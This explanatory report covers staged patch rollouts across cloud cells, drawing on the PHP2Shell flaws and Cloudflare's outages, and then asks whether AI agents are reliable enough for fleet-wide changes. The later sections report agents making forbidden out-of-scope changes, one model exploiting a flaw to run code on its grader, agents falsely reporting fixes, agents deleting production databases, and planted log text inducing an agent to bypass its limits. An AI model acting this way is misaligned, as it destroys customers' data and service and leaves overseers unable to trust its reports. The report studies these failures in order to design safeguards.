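In October 2026 researchers disclosed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. Its developers scheduled corrected versions for 14:00 UTC on October 21. But the flaws' ID numbers leaked the day before, and a security firm mistakenly published a video of a working attack. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reports that Fastly, which carries traffic for websites, saw the first request from a tool named after the flaws at 03:59, ten hours before the scheduled fix. Its senders labeled about a third of the traffic from such tools as defensive.

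According to *Cloudflare détecte des millions de tentatives d'exploitation*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, counted thousands of exploitation attempts across its network in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands within 45 minutes of it, and millions by late that evening. These were attempts, not break-ins, but a company that spent a day watching its first patched cell would have left the other 99 exposed to them.

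The FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA told organizations to patch immediately or take vulnerable systems offline, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. Some French public bodies took their websites down. An offline cell is safe from this attack, but its 50 tenants can't enter invoices, which is much the same harm a faulty fix might have caused.

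A fast rollout is easier to justify when every cell is already down, because a bad fix has less left to break. In June 2025, Google switched off its faulty quota check everywhere within 40 minutes, and few customers would have wanted it to wait a day between regions.

The gate that limits a hijacked coordinator would also delay an urgent fix, because it takes about 20 hours to open all 100 cells.

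### Cloudflare's two outages

The November outage involved a file of traits that help Cloudflare's software recognize automated traffic. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that Cloudflare refreshes the file every few minutes because attackers change their tactics quickly.

That day, a change to database permissions made the program that builds the file include duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software that read it had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed. Failures began at about 11:20 UTC, and most traffic did not flow normally until 14:30.

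Engineers had introduced the database change gradually, but this gave little protection because Cloudflare sent each file generated from the database to its whole network at once. The gradual change also made the fault harder to diagnose. Every five minutes, the program produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database it used, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the team at first suspected an attack.

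The December outage began with an urgent security fix. Cloudflare (2025) gives this sequence for December 5:

1. Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each request in memory to look for attacks. To protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, engineers began raising the limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They did this gradually.
2. An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so engineers decided to turn it off.
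3. At 08:47 UTC they turned it off through a worldwide setting, which reached the whole network within a minute.
4. In an older version of Cloudflare's traffic software, this triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites that used that version with Cloudflare's standard firewall rules returned errors.

The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12, 25 minutes after the outage began.

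The security fix went out in stages, but a side change that looked harmless went everywhere at once. Pausing for a few minutes after the first location would probably have exposed the bug, if that location ran the older software. The outage is therefore strong evidence against exempting small changes from staging during an emergency. It doesn't show that a few minutes' delay would have put customers at much greater risk from the React flaw.

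Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says the ability to make instant worldwide changes is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary", and Snapstone now rolls out most of these changes in stages.

### Did mass patching cause the outages of November 2026?

A run of outages a year later seemed to show the same danger on a larger scale. US Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton ruled out cyberattacks and said organizations were patching vulnerabilities "on much larger scale" than before, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026). AI models had found thousands of vulnerabilities in the preceding months, and each needed a fix.

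Officials and the organizations involved gave these causes:

| Affected | Date | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's email and other office services | November 12–13 | A defect dating from July, exposed by a shift in traffic |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | November 13 | Network work that overloaded older equipment |
| JPMorgan Chase | November 16 | A software bug |
| Apple | November 17 | A faulty internal update |
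| NSA | November 17 | Patches for the PHP flaws, according to Clayton |

The NSA case is the best evidence for the link. Clayton said some systems had failed to come back up after patching, including at the NSA, and several sources told CBS News the same. The agency itself spoke of routine maintenance. The outage came 27 days after the NSA had urged everyone else to patch immediately, so it isn't clear how rushed this patch was.

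Microsoft's outage was far larger and doesn't fit the explanation well. International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that it lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and traces it to a bug in an earlier fix to Microsoft's network gateway servers. The bug stayed dormant under normal loads and surfaced after Microsoft added servers with more processor cores and moved traffic from Teams, its chat and meeting service, back to the main gateway. About 14% of server capacity was offline for unrelated reasons, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), and a mechanism meant to contain the failure didn't work. A few more days of staging in July might well have missed this latent bug.

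ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the FAA's trouble began when replacing copper wire with fiber-optic cable flooded an older system with data. Chase's bug and Apple's update could have involved security patches, but neither company said so in its brief explanation. Several experts told ABC News that the patching theory was plausible, while others said there was too little public evidence to confirm it.

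Outage counts don't settle the question either. TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) cites an analysis by the AI researcher Rohit Krishnan that found this was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013. But in *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026), Mark Giles, research director at the company that owns the outage tracker Downdetector, said the run looked like a bit of a coincidence. Excluding the pandemic years, Downdetector's US and UK figures have fallen since about 2022, a trend that is compatible with one bad week.

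Senator Mark Warner said more broadly that AI was creating pressure to patch vulnerabilities immediately and often all at once, straining systems not built for that pace (Starks, 2026, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*). A security executive told TechRadar that teams no longer have time to test updates and introduce them gradually. Both statements credibly describe the pressure, but they don't explain the Microsoft or FAA failures. Cloudflare's December outage is better evidence of what a hurried response can do, because the company published the whole sequence of events.

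### When staging is worth the delay

The invoicing company can compare the two dangers directly. Suppose it has a fix for all 100 cells and can install it everywhere today or in waves of 1, 4, 15 and 80 on successive days. The second wave waits one day, the third two and the fourth three:

4 × 1 + 15 × 2 + 80 × 3 = 274 cell-days without the fix

If each unpatched cell has a 0.1% chance of being attacked successfully each day, the wait costs about 0.27 cells on average. Against this, staging limits the damage if the fix is faulty. With the wave formula and a 50% chance that a faulty cell shows the fault in a day, about 3.5 cells suffer instead of 100, a saving of 96.5. If *q* is the chance that the fix is faulty, staging is better when

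q × 96.5 > cells attacked during the wait

At 0.1% a day, the threshold is 0.27 / 96.5, or about 0.3%. Higher attack rates raise it:

| Daily chance of attack per unpatched cell | Cells attacked during the wait | Staging is better if the fix's chance of being faulty exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 2.7 | 2.8% |
| 10% | 24.9 | 26% |
| 50% | 83.3 | 86% |

If attackers have barely noticed a flaw, even a careful team would struggle to be 99.7% sure of its fix, so it should stage the change. At 10% a day, installing an ordinary fix everywhere makes more sense unless the team seriously doubts the fix. The last row is similar to a case where a thief is already using a stolen credential. Hidden faults change these results only a little. If a tenth of faulty fixes show no symptoms in any early cell, the 26% threshold rises to 29%.

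The calculation assumes that an attack and a faulty fix do equal harm to a cell. That is often wrong, because the company can undo a crash in half an hour but can't take back stolen invoices. If an attack does ten times as much harm as a faulty fix, each threshold is ten times as high. At 1% a day the threshold becomes 28%, and at 10% a day staging over three days is never worthwhile. If the faulty fix might corrupt invoices permanently, the thresholds are lower.

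The calculation also leaves out exposure after a fix fails. If it fails in the first cell, the other 99 stay unpatched until engineers correct it. Rolling back a faulty fix installed everywhere would expose all 100 cells again, so the two omissions partly cancel. The daily chance of attack also varies. In the PHP case, attempts multiplied within hours, so the company should use the rate it expects over the next few days, not last week's.

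### Shorter waits

A company doesn't have to choose between three days and no staging at all. The next table assumes a 10% daily chance of attack. It also assumes that a faulty cell has a 50% chance of showing its fault within a day, with the same chance in each hour that the fault hasn't yet appeared. The figures are the average number of cells harmed by attacks or by the fix:

| Wait between waves | Fix has a 5% chance of being faulty | Fix has a 20% chance of being faulty |
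|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| One hour | 4.3 | 13.7 |
| Six hours | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| One day | 25.1 | 25.6 |

Waiting an hour is best for the safer fix, and waiting six hours is best for the riskier one. A full day is the worst choice for both. Faults like Cloudflare's in December appear within minutes, so even ten-minute waits would catch many of them.

Cloudflare briefly tested its repair during the November outage, confirming at 14:24 that the old version of the file restored service before sending it everywhere by 14:30. Microsoft installed its repair in batches even though the service was already down, disconnecting and restarting one group of servers at a time. Working in batches also helps because even a correct repair can cause an overload if all users return at once. After Cloudflare restored its file, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its customer dashboard for most of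 an hour.

### Reversible measures and off switches

The company can also reduce the danger before installing the real fix. Cloudflare (2026) turned on firewall rules against the PHP flaws by default before the flaws were made public. The rules were active from 03:02 UTC, almost an hour before Fastly saw its first named tool. In November 2026 Cloudflare (2026) did something similar for a flaw in web applications written in the Ruby programming language, including for customers on its free plan.

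Firewall rules are only a partial defense. Attackers altered their requests to get around the PHP rules, and Cloudflare still told customers to install the PHP update. But if a rule cuts the daily chance of attack from 10% to 1%, the threshold for staging the real fix falls from 26% to 2.8%, and the company gains time to test the fix properly.

The company should try the rule in one cell for a few minutes before using it everywhere, because the rule itself can be faulty and block genuine invoices, for example. Cloudflare's December outage began during work on this kind of protection. Removing a rule is easier than reversing a software update that has already saved data in a new format.

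Engineers can rely on an off switch only if they have tested it for the job. After the November outage, Cloudflare planned to add more global kill switches. One of its existing switches then set off the December outage. Engineers followed the written procedure and had used that switch successfully several times before, but they had never applied it to a rule that runs other rules. The invoicing company should test each switch in one cell on an ordinary day, with every type of feature it might have to turn off.

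Engineers can also make software less fragile when it receives a bad change. Since its outages, Cloudflare has designed critical systems to keep the last working configuration if they can't read a new one. This would help with an unreadable file like November's, but not with a readable instruction that is wrong. In a security emergency, a cell that keeps its old settings also stays exposed, so it has to report that it rejected the new ones.

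### Who holds break-glass access

Some emergencies will still require someone to override the gate using *break-glass access*, which bypasses normal safeguards and is logged for review. Cloudflare's security controls kept engineers from tools they needed during both outages. Some of its internal systems also depended on services that had failed. Only a handful of people had break-glass access, and it covered few tools.

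By spring 2026 Cloudflare had built backup ways to authorize people for 18 key services. It tested them on April 7 in a drill with more than 200 staff. The invoicing company would also need an emergency login that doesn't depend on the systems that might fail. If the login runs in cell 12 or requires the coordinator's approval, it may be unavailable when someone has to use it.

Only people should have this break-glass access. An attacker who can write to a log or an invoice memo can invent an emergency there, and an agent with the access might respond by bypassing the limits on its reach.

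The agent can still do most of the preparation by listing the exposed cells, drafting the change and its reversal, and showing how the first cell responded. Two engineers then confirm the emergency using a source the agent doesn't control, and open the gate for that one operation in all 100 cells for one hour. The checker still blocks everything else.

This takes little time. If the engineers take 15 minutes to respond and the daily chance of attack is 10%, the wait adds about 0.1 harmed cells on average. Even at 50% a day, it adds only 0.7.

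Fifteen minutes is too long to wait if a thief is already deleting tenants' data. For that case, the company could approve in advance one emergency operation that the coordinator can send everywhere immediately. The operation would suspend an administrative credential that no cell needs to serve its customers. An attacker who tricked the coordinator into suspending the credential could interrupt maintenance, but tenants could still enter invoices.

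## Are AI agents reliable enough for fleet-wide changes?

Ordinary programs have been allowed to change whole fleets for years. Amazon's pipelines, for example, install new code in every region, usually with nobody watching. But engineers write and test the steps of those programs beforehand. An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can check in advance what it will do in any given part of the fleet.

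A script can fail when a cell differs from what its author expected. Suppose the invoicing company's upgrade script assumes that every cell has free disk space, and cell 74 has none. The script stops or, worse, carries on with half the files installed. An agent could notice the full disk and delete files to make room, but the same freedom to adapt means it might delete old invoices.

### Repairs on live test systems

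In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models 20 broken systems to repair. The systems were versions of a workplace chat service, an online shop and a business management program, all running on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines. Each trial used a fresh copy of a system with one or more planted faults, and simulated customers kept using it during the trial. The agent had an hour and could read logs and measurements, but it had limited tools for making changes.

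To pass, the service had to stay healthy for three minutes after the agent finished. The repair also had to survive a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault, and the agent had to leave protected data and unrelated settings alone. Across 3,000 trials, the best configuration passed 64.3% of the time. These are the results for five of the models, averaged over their reasoning settings:

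| Model | Passed | Estimated chance of passing the same task five times in a row | Failed after a forbidden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 33% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 18% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | 10% | 6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 31% | 4% | 21% |

The last column is a share of all trials and leaves out runs that never finished, so the true figures may be higher. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 passed at similar rates, but Opus made forbidden changes far more often. A company choosing an agent for 100 cells should look at both the pass rate and the rate of forbidden changes.

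Fu and colleagues classified 1,948 failures, of which 448 involved a forbidden change. In 261 of these, the agent changed a part of the system other than the one with the fault. In another 57, it changed the right setting but exceeded the allowed limit. The agents' tools allowed these changes even though the task didn't. A checker that enforced the task's limits would have blocked them, although the agents might still have failed to repair the fault.

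Agents were often better at finding the repair than at knowing when to stop. They carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 trials, but 41% of those trials failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog remained. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, often because it kept making changes after fixing the problem. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, going from the lowest setting to the highest raised the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8% and more than doubled the cost.

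Claude Opus 5 also went outside its assigned system when an earlier version of Fu and colleagues' tasks omitted the instructions for submitting a result. It exploited a flaw to run its own code on the machine that graded the work. Credentials limited to one cell would not necessarily stop an agent that finds a similar flaw between two cells.

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested older models on 90 problems in *SREGym* but varied the conditions more. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, correctly diagnosed and repaired 60.7% of the problems using Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 53.7% when minor, unrelated faults came and went in the background. Agents tended to investigate the first plausible anomaly they found. In several cases, they found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it was unrelated to that anomaly.

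Unfamiliar failures were harder. Without background faults, Claude Code solved 60.8% of the problems taken from older benchmarks but only 28.2% of the 13 problems involving new kinds of failure. It solved 48.7% of the new problems when background faults were added, so results from such a small set are only rough estimates. In one of the new problems, a disk intermittently failed to return data. Every agent Clark and colleagues describe blamed the application, and none proposed checking the disk. If cell 30 had such a disk during an upgrade, an agent might blame the new version and start changing its settings.

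Agents sometimes repaired a fault they had first misdiagnosed. Claude Code did so in 54% of such cases. That may be good enough for one broken system, but it is a poor reason to copy the repair to 99 others.

Diagnosis is difficult even when agents don't have to repair anything. *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) tests whether models can identify the causes of Kubernetes incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% when the benchmark launched in May (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The original benchmark, *ITBench* (Jha, 2025), also covered repairs, and agents resolved only 11.4% of its reliability scenarios. The tasks differ too much for the two figures to measure progress.

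Companies report better results from their own systems. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) lists an agent, XiHe, that assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and was 94.6% accurate. Another, DualLane, had an agent-induced error rate of 7.1% after more than a year. The survey cautions that every such report comes from the operator that built the agent.

### From one system to a hundred cells

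None of these tests had an agent make the same change in 100 slightly different cells. A success rate that looks high for a single system can be too low for a fleet. An agent that succeeds in 99% of cells, and damages or fails to update the rest, has only a 37% chance of getting all 100 right. At 99.9% per cell, that chance rises to 90%, but for a company with 1,000 accounts it is back to 37%. These probabilities assume that failures are independent. If agents share a blind spot, most changes could succeed in every cell while others fail in dozens.

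The benchmark scores probably understate how well agents handle routine upgrades, because Fu and colleagues chose tasks that would expose weaknesses. Even in 2025, agents handled simple cloud tasks fairly well. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that a GPT-4-era agent using typed commands created virtual machines in every trial. It completed only two thirds of updates to existing machines, where it had to account for what was already there.

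Real cells accumulate changes over the years that test systems don't have. One might have an unusual setting because a large tenant asked for it three years ago. An agent upgrading 100 cells has to recognize which differences matter, and a test that starts from a fresh copy of one system doesn't measure whether it can.

Fu and colleagues also ran a scripted repair for each of their 20 tasks, and all 20 passed. The people who wrote the scripts knew what was wrong, so comparing this result with the agents' isn't fair. Still, it suggests that an agent could work out the change in a test cell, and engineers could turn the change into a script and run it through the waves. The agent would then be needed only where the script stops. If the script stops in five of the invoicing company's 100 cells, the agent needs write access only to those five, one at a time.

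### How much undo helps

An agent that can reverse its mistakes doesn't have to be right the first time. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a repair system around this idea. For each attempt:

1. The system records the current state and measures how serious the problem is.
2. The agent carries out a plan of at most 20 commands, while no other agent may make changes.
3. The system measures the problem again.
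4. If the problem is no worse, the system keeps the changes. If it is worse, or the system has crashed, an undo program reverses the commands in order, starting with the last.
5. If the fault remains, the agent tries a different plan.

The measure of seriousness is a weighted sum:

severity = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees, and L the number of unhealthy machines. In one example, a bad software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and undoing the change brings it back to 15, but customers experience the higher severity until then.

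STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For instance, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Using GPT-4o, it solved nine of 13 repair problems. When it could retry but not undo a failed repair first, it solved three, and with only one attempt it solved two. Being able to undo made a large difference, though the sample is small and the model is old.

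An undo triggered by measurements works only if those measurements detect the damage. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alert when a script deleted customers' sites, so a score based on alerts might not have changed. Restoring a setting also doesn't recall a sent email or record the invoices that a tenant couldn't enter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still a practical challenge when it involves application data or external systems.

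An agent may not know whether its last action worked. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as renewing a subscription, where the action succeeded but the confirmation was withheld. Agents running on small open models completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation was missing, they recovered correctly in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Simply retrying caused duplicates, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of trials. Two larger commercial models showed a similar gap.

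The usual remedy is to attach a unique label to each request so that the receiving system can detect and ignore repeats. This raised recovery on subscription renewals from 40% to 100%, but had no effect where the receiving system didn't check the labels. In a move from cell 12 to cell 47, the executor could use the ticket and step numbers as a label, but cell 47 has to check them or it may import the same invoices twice.

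STRATUS also lets only one agent make changes at a time, while a fleet-wide change might involve dozens of executors. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) describes how two agents that are unaware of each other can undo each other's work, even though each does what its own task requires. One has to delete a server permanently, and the other has to delete it and create a replacement. If the replacement is created first, the other agent's deletion fails because the original server is already gone, and that agent keeps retrying until it deletes the replacement.

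Such conflicts can occur even when the infrastructure is divided, because the parts may still depend on something shared, like the invoicing company's network account. Li and colleagues propose a layer called CloudWeaver that checks each operation against everything in progress. If two operations conflict, one waits, and its agent learns which task is blocking it.

One test of CloudWeaver used six operations on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Running them one after another took 33 seconds. Running them in parallel took 18 seconds, but Azure rejected one because two agents were changing the same network. CloudWeaver completed all six in 26 seconds. Six operations are too few to tell us much about a fleet, but the test shows that separate agents can conflict even when their requests look independent.

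### Acting on the wrong target

An agent can carry out a task correctly but on the wrong cell. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,208 instructions for 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting an old software branch or restarting a service. Some instructions named the exact target, while others used phrases like "the old one" that could refer to several targets. The agents ran without human approval.

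When the agents acted, they touched the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8–67.8% of runs, depending on the model and software. Of the runs in which agents acted, 67.9% were safe and correct when the wording identified the target most clearly, compared with 8.6% when it was vaguest. Agents were about as likely to act when a mistake could spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

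These models were smaller than the ones a company would probably choose for this job, and many of the instructions were deliberately vague, so the rates are higher than they would be for a well-specified upgrade. But the weakness matters especially for cells, because an agent working among a hundred nearly identical copies has many wrong targets it could change. Agents also exceeded their scope most often on controls that many services share, such as traffic routing and capacity. The company should therefore give an agent a cell number and a credential that works only in that cell.

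In December 2025, an engineer reportedly asked Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a small problem in AWS's Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending. Kiro deleted the production environment in order to rebuild it, and the service was down for 13 hours in one of AWS's regions in mainland China. The *Financial Times* reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the incident. The account here relies on a summary of that report by Docker, which sells isolated environments for such agents.

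Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI as the story claims". It also announced mandatory peer review for access to production.

The two accounts are compatible. Kiro had the engineer's operator-level access and didn't need a second person's approval, which explains how one decision could delete a live service. It doesn't explain why the agent chose such a drastic repair for a small bug, and Amazon's answer doesn't either. Either way, a narrower credential would have prevented the outage, as would a ban on deletions like the one the DevOps Agent has.

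In the 2026 PocketOS incident, an agent reportedly working on a staging (test) environment deleted the company's production database and its backups. Car rental businesses that relied on the system lost service. Ji and colleagues attribute this to an instruction that didn't enforce the intended scope, but no instruction can enforce scope on an agent that misreads it. The agent's judgment led it outside its task, and its permissions allowed the mistake to affect customers. A credential valid only in staging would have protected the production database, and separate credentials for the backups would have made recovery possible.

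Permissions alone can't prevent disruption during a fleet-wide upgrade. An agent that installs software has to be able to stop and restart it, and doing so at a bad moment or in every cell can interrupt service.

A model that completes more repairs may also make more forbidden changes. In the trials by Fu and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 39%, but about 14% of Claude Fable 5.1's trials failed after a forbidden change, compared with 6% of GPT-6 Sol's. The invoicing company should treat a switch to another model as a new change and start again with one cell, even if the instructions stay the same.

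### Approving 1,000 changes

After outages of its online store in March 2026, Amazon required two people to approve every change to about 335 important systems for 90 days, according to Docker. Approval is harder to organize when one task makes a change in each of 1,000 accounts, because a reviewer spending 30 seconds on each change would need eight hours and 20 minutes. Approving the whole batch at once is quick, but it means that nobody checks the individual accounts.

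There is little direct evidence on how carefully people review many agent requests in a row. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic gave approval fatigue as a reason for offering a mode with fewer prompts, but the figure by itself doesn't show that people are careless. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 93% and stop every harmful one. Someone who approved 93% at random, without reading, would have the same approval rate but let through about nine of every ten harmful requests.

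*Approving a plan* lets people focus their review on one document. This works well if the plan contains the exact commands, a list of account numbers, and the conditions for stopping. A program can then check each account's commands against the plan before they run. Approving a goal, such as "upgrade the remaining old accounts", leaves the agent to decide which accounts are old and what to do in each. The agent's credential should also expire once the approved commands have run. In Fu and colleagues' trials, agents that left the system alone after completing the reference repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that made further changes.

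*Approving a sample* is a good way to find mistakes that recur. If *b* of *N* accounts have a harmful change and a reviewer looks at *n* chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)^b

For 1,000 accounts, assuming the reviewer recognizes a harmful change on sight:

| Accounts with a harmful change | Review 50 (25 minutes) | Review 250 (about two hours) |
|---|---|---|
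| 1 | 5% | 25% |
| 10 | 40% | 94% |
| 100 | More than 99% | More than 99% |

A sample of 50 accounts would almost certainly expose a misunderstanding that affects a tenth of them, but it would probably miss an instruction that a tenant planted in one account. The reviewer also has to see the sample before the changes run, or the mistake will already have reached the other accounts.

*Approving only exceptions* gives unusual accounts the most attention. If 5% of the accounts don't match the plan, 50 requests still need approval, which again takes 25 minutes. Deciding what counts as an exception is the difficult part.

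An agent's own report isn't a safe basis for judging whether a fleet-wide change worked. Fu and colleagues altered one task so that the fault came back about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent tested the system during a brief moment when everything worked and reported that it had fixed the problem. The automatic checks rejected all 11 reports.

A second model may flag far too many cases or too few. Fu and colleagues had four models look for suspicious behavior in the same 2,272 repair trials. Claude Opus 5 flagged 15% and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68%, and nobody has established which was more accurate. At those rates, people would have either 150 or 680 cases to review in a batch of 1,000 accounts.

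How often an agent asks questions also depends on how a company sets it up. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the same small OpenAI model asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's own coding software and in 10.5% with another company's. An ordinary program can check commands, account numbers and limits against the approved plan more consistently, but it can't detect errors in the plan itself.

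These methods work better together. Two engineers could approve the plan, a program could hold back every account that deviates from it, and a reviewer could check those accounts and 50 random ones that appear to match. If the program held back 50 accounts, the review would take 50 minutes instead of more than eight hours.

The company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding dangerous-looking but harmless requests to their queue, such as one to delete a database in an account that doesn't exist. If the reviewers approve eight of 20 such requests, the company should shorten the queue before giving the agent access to more accounts.
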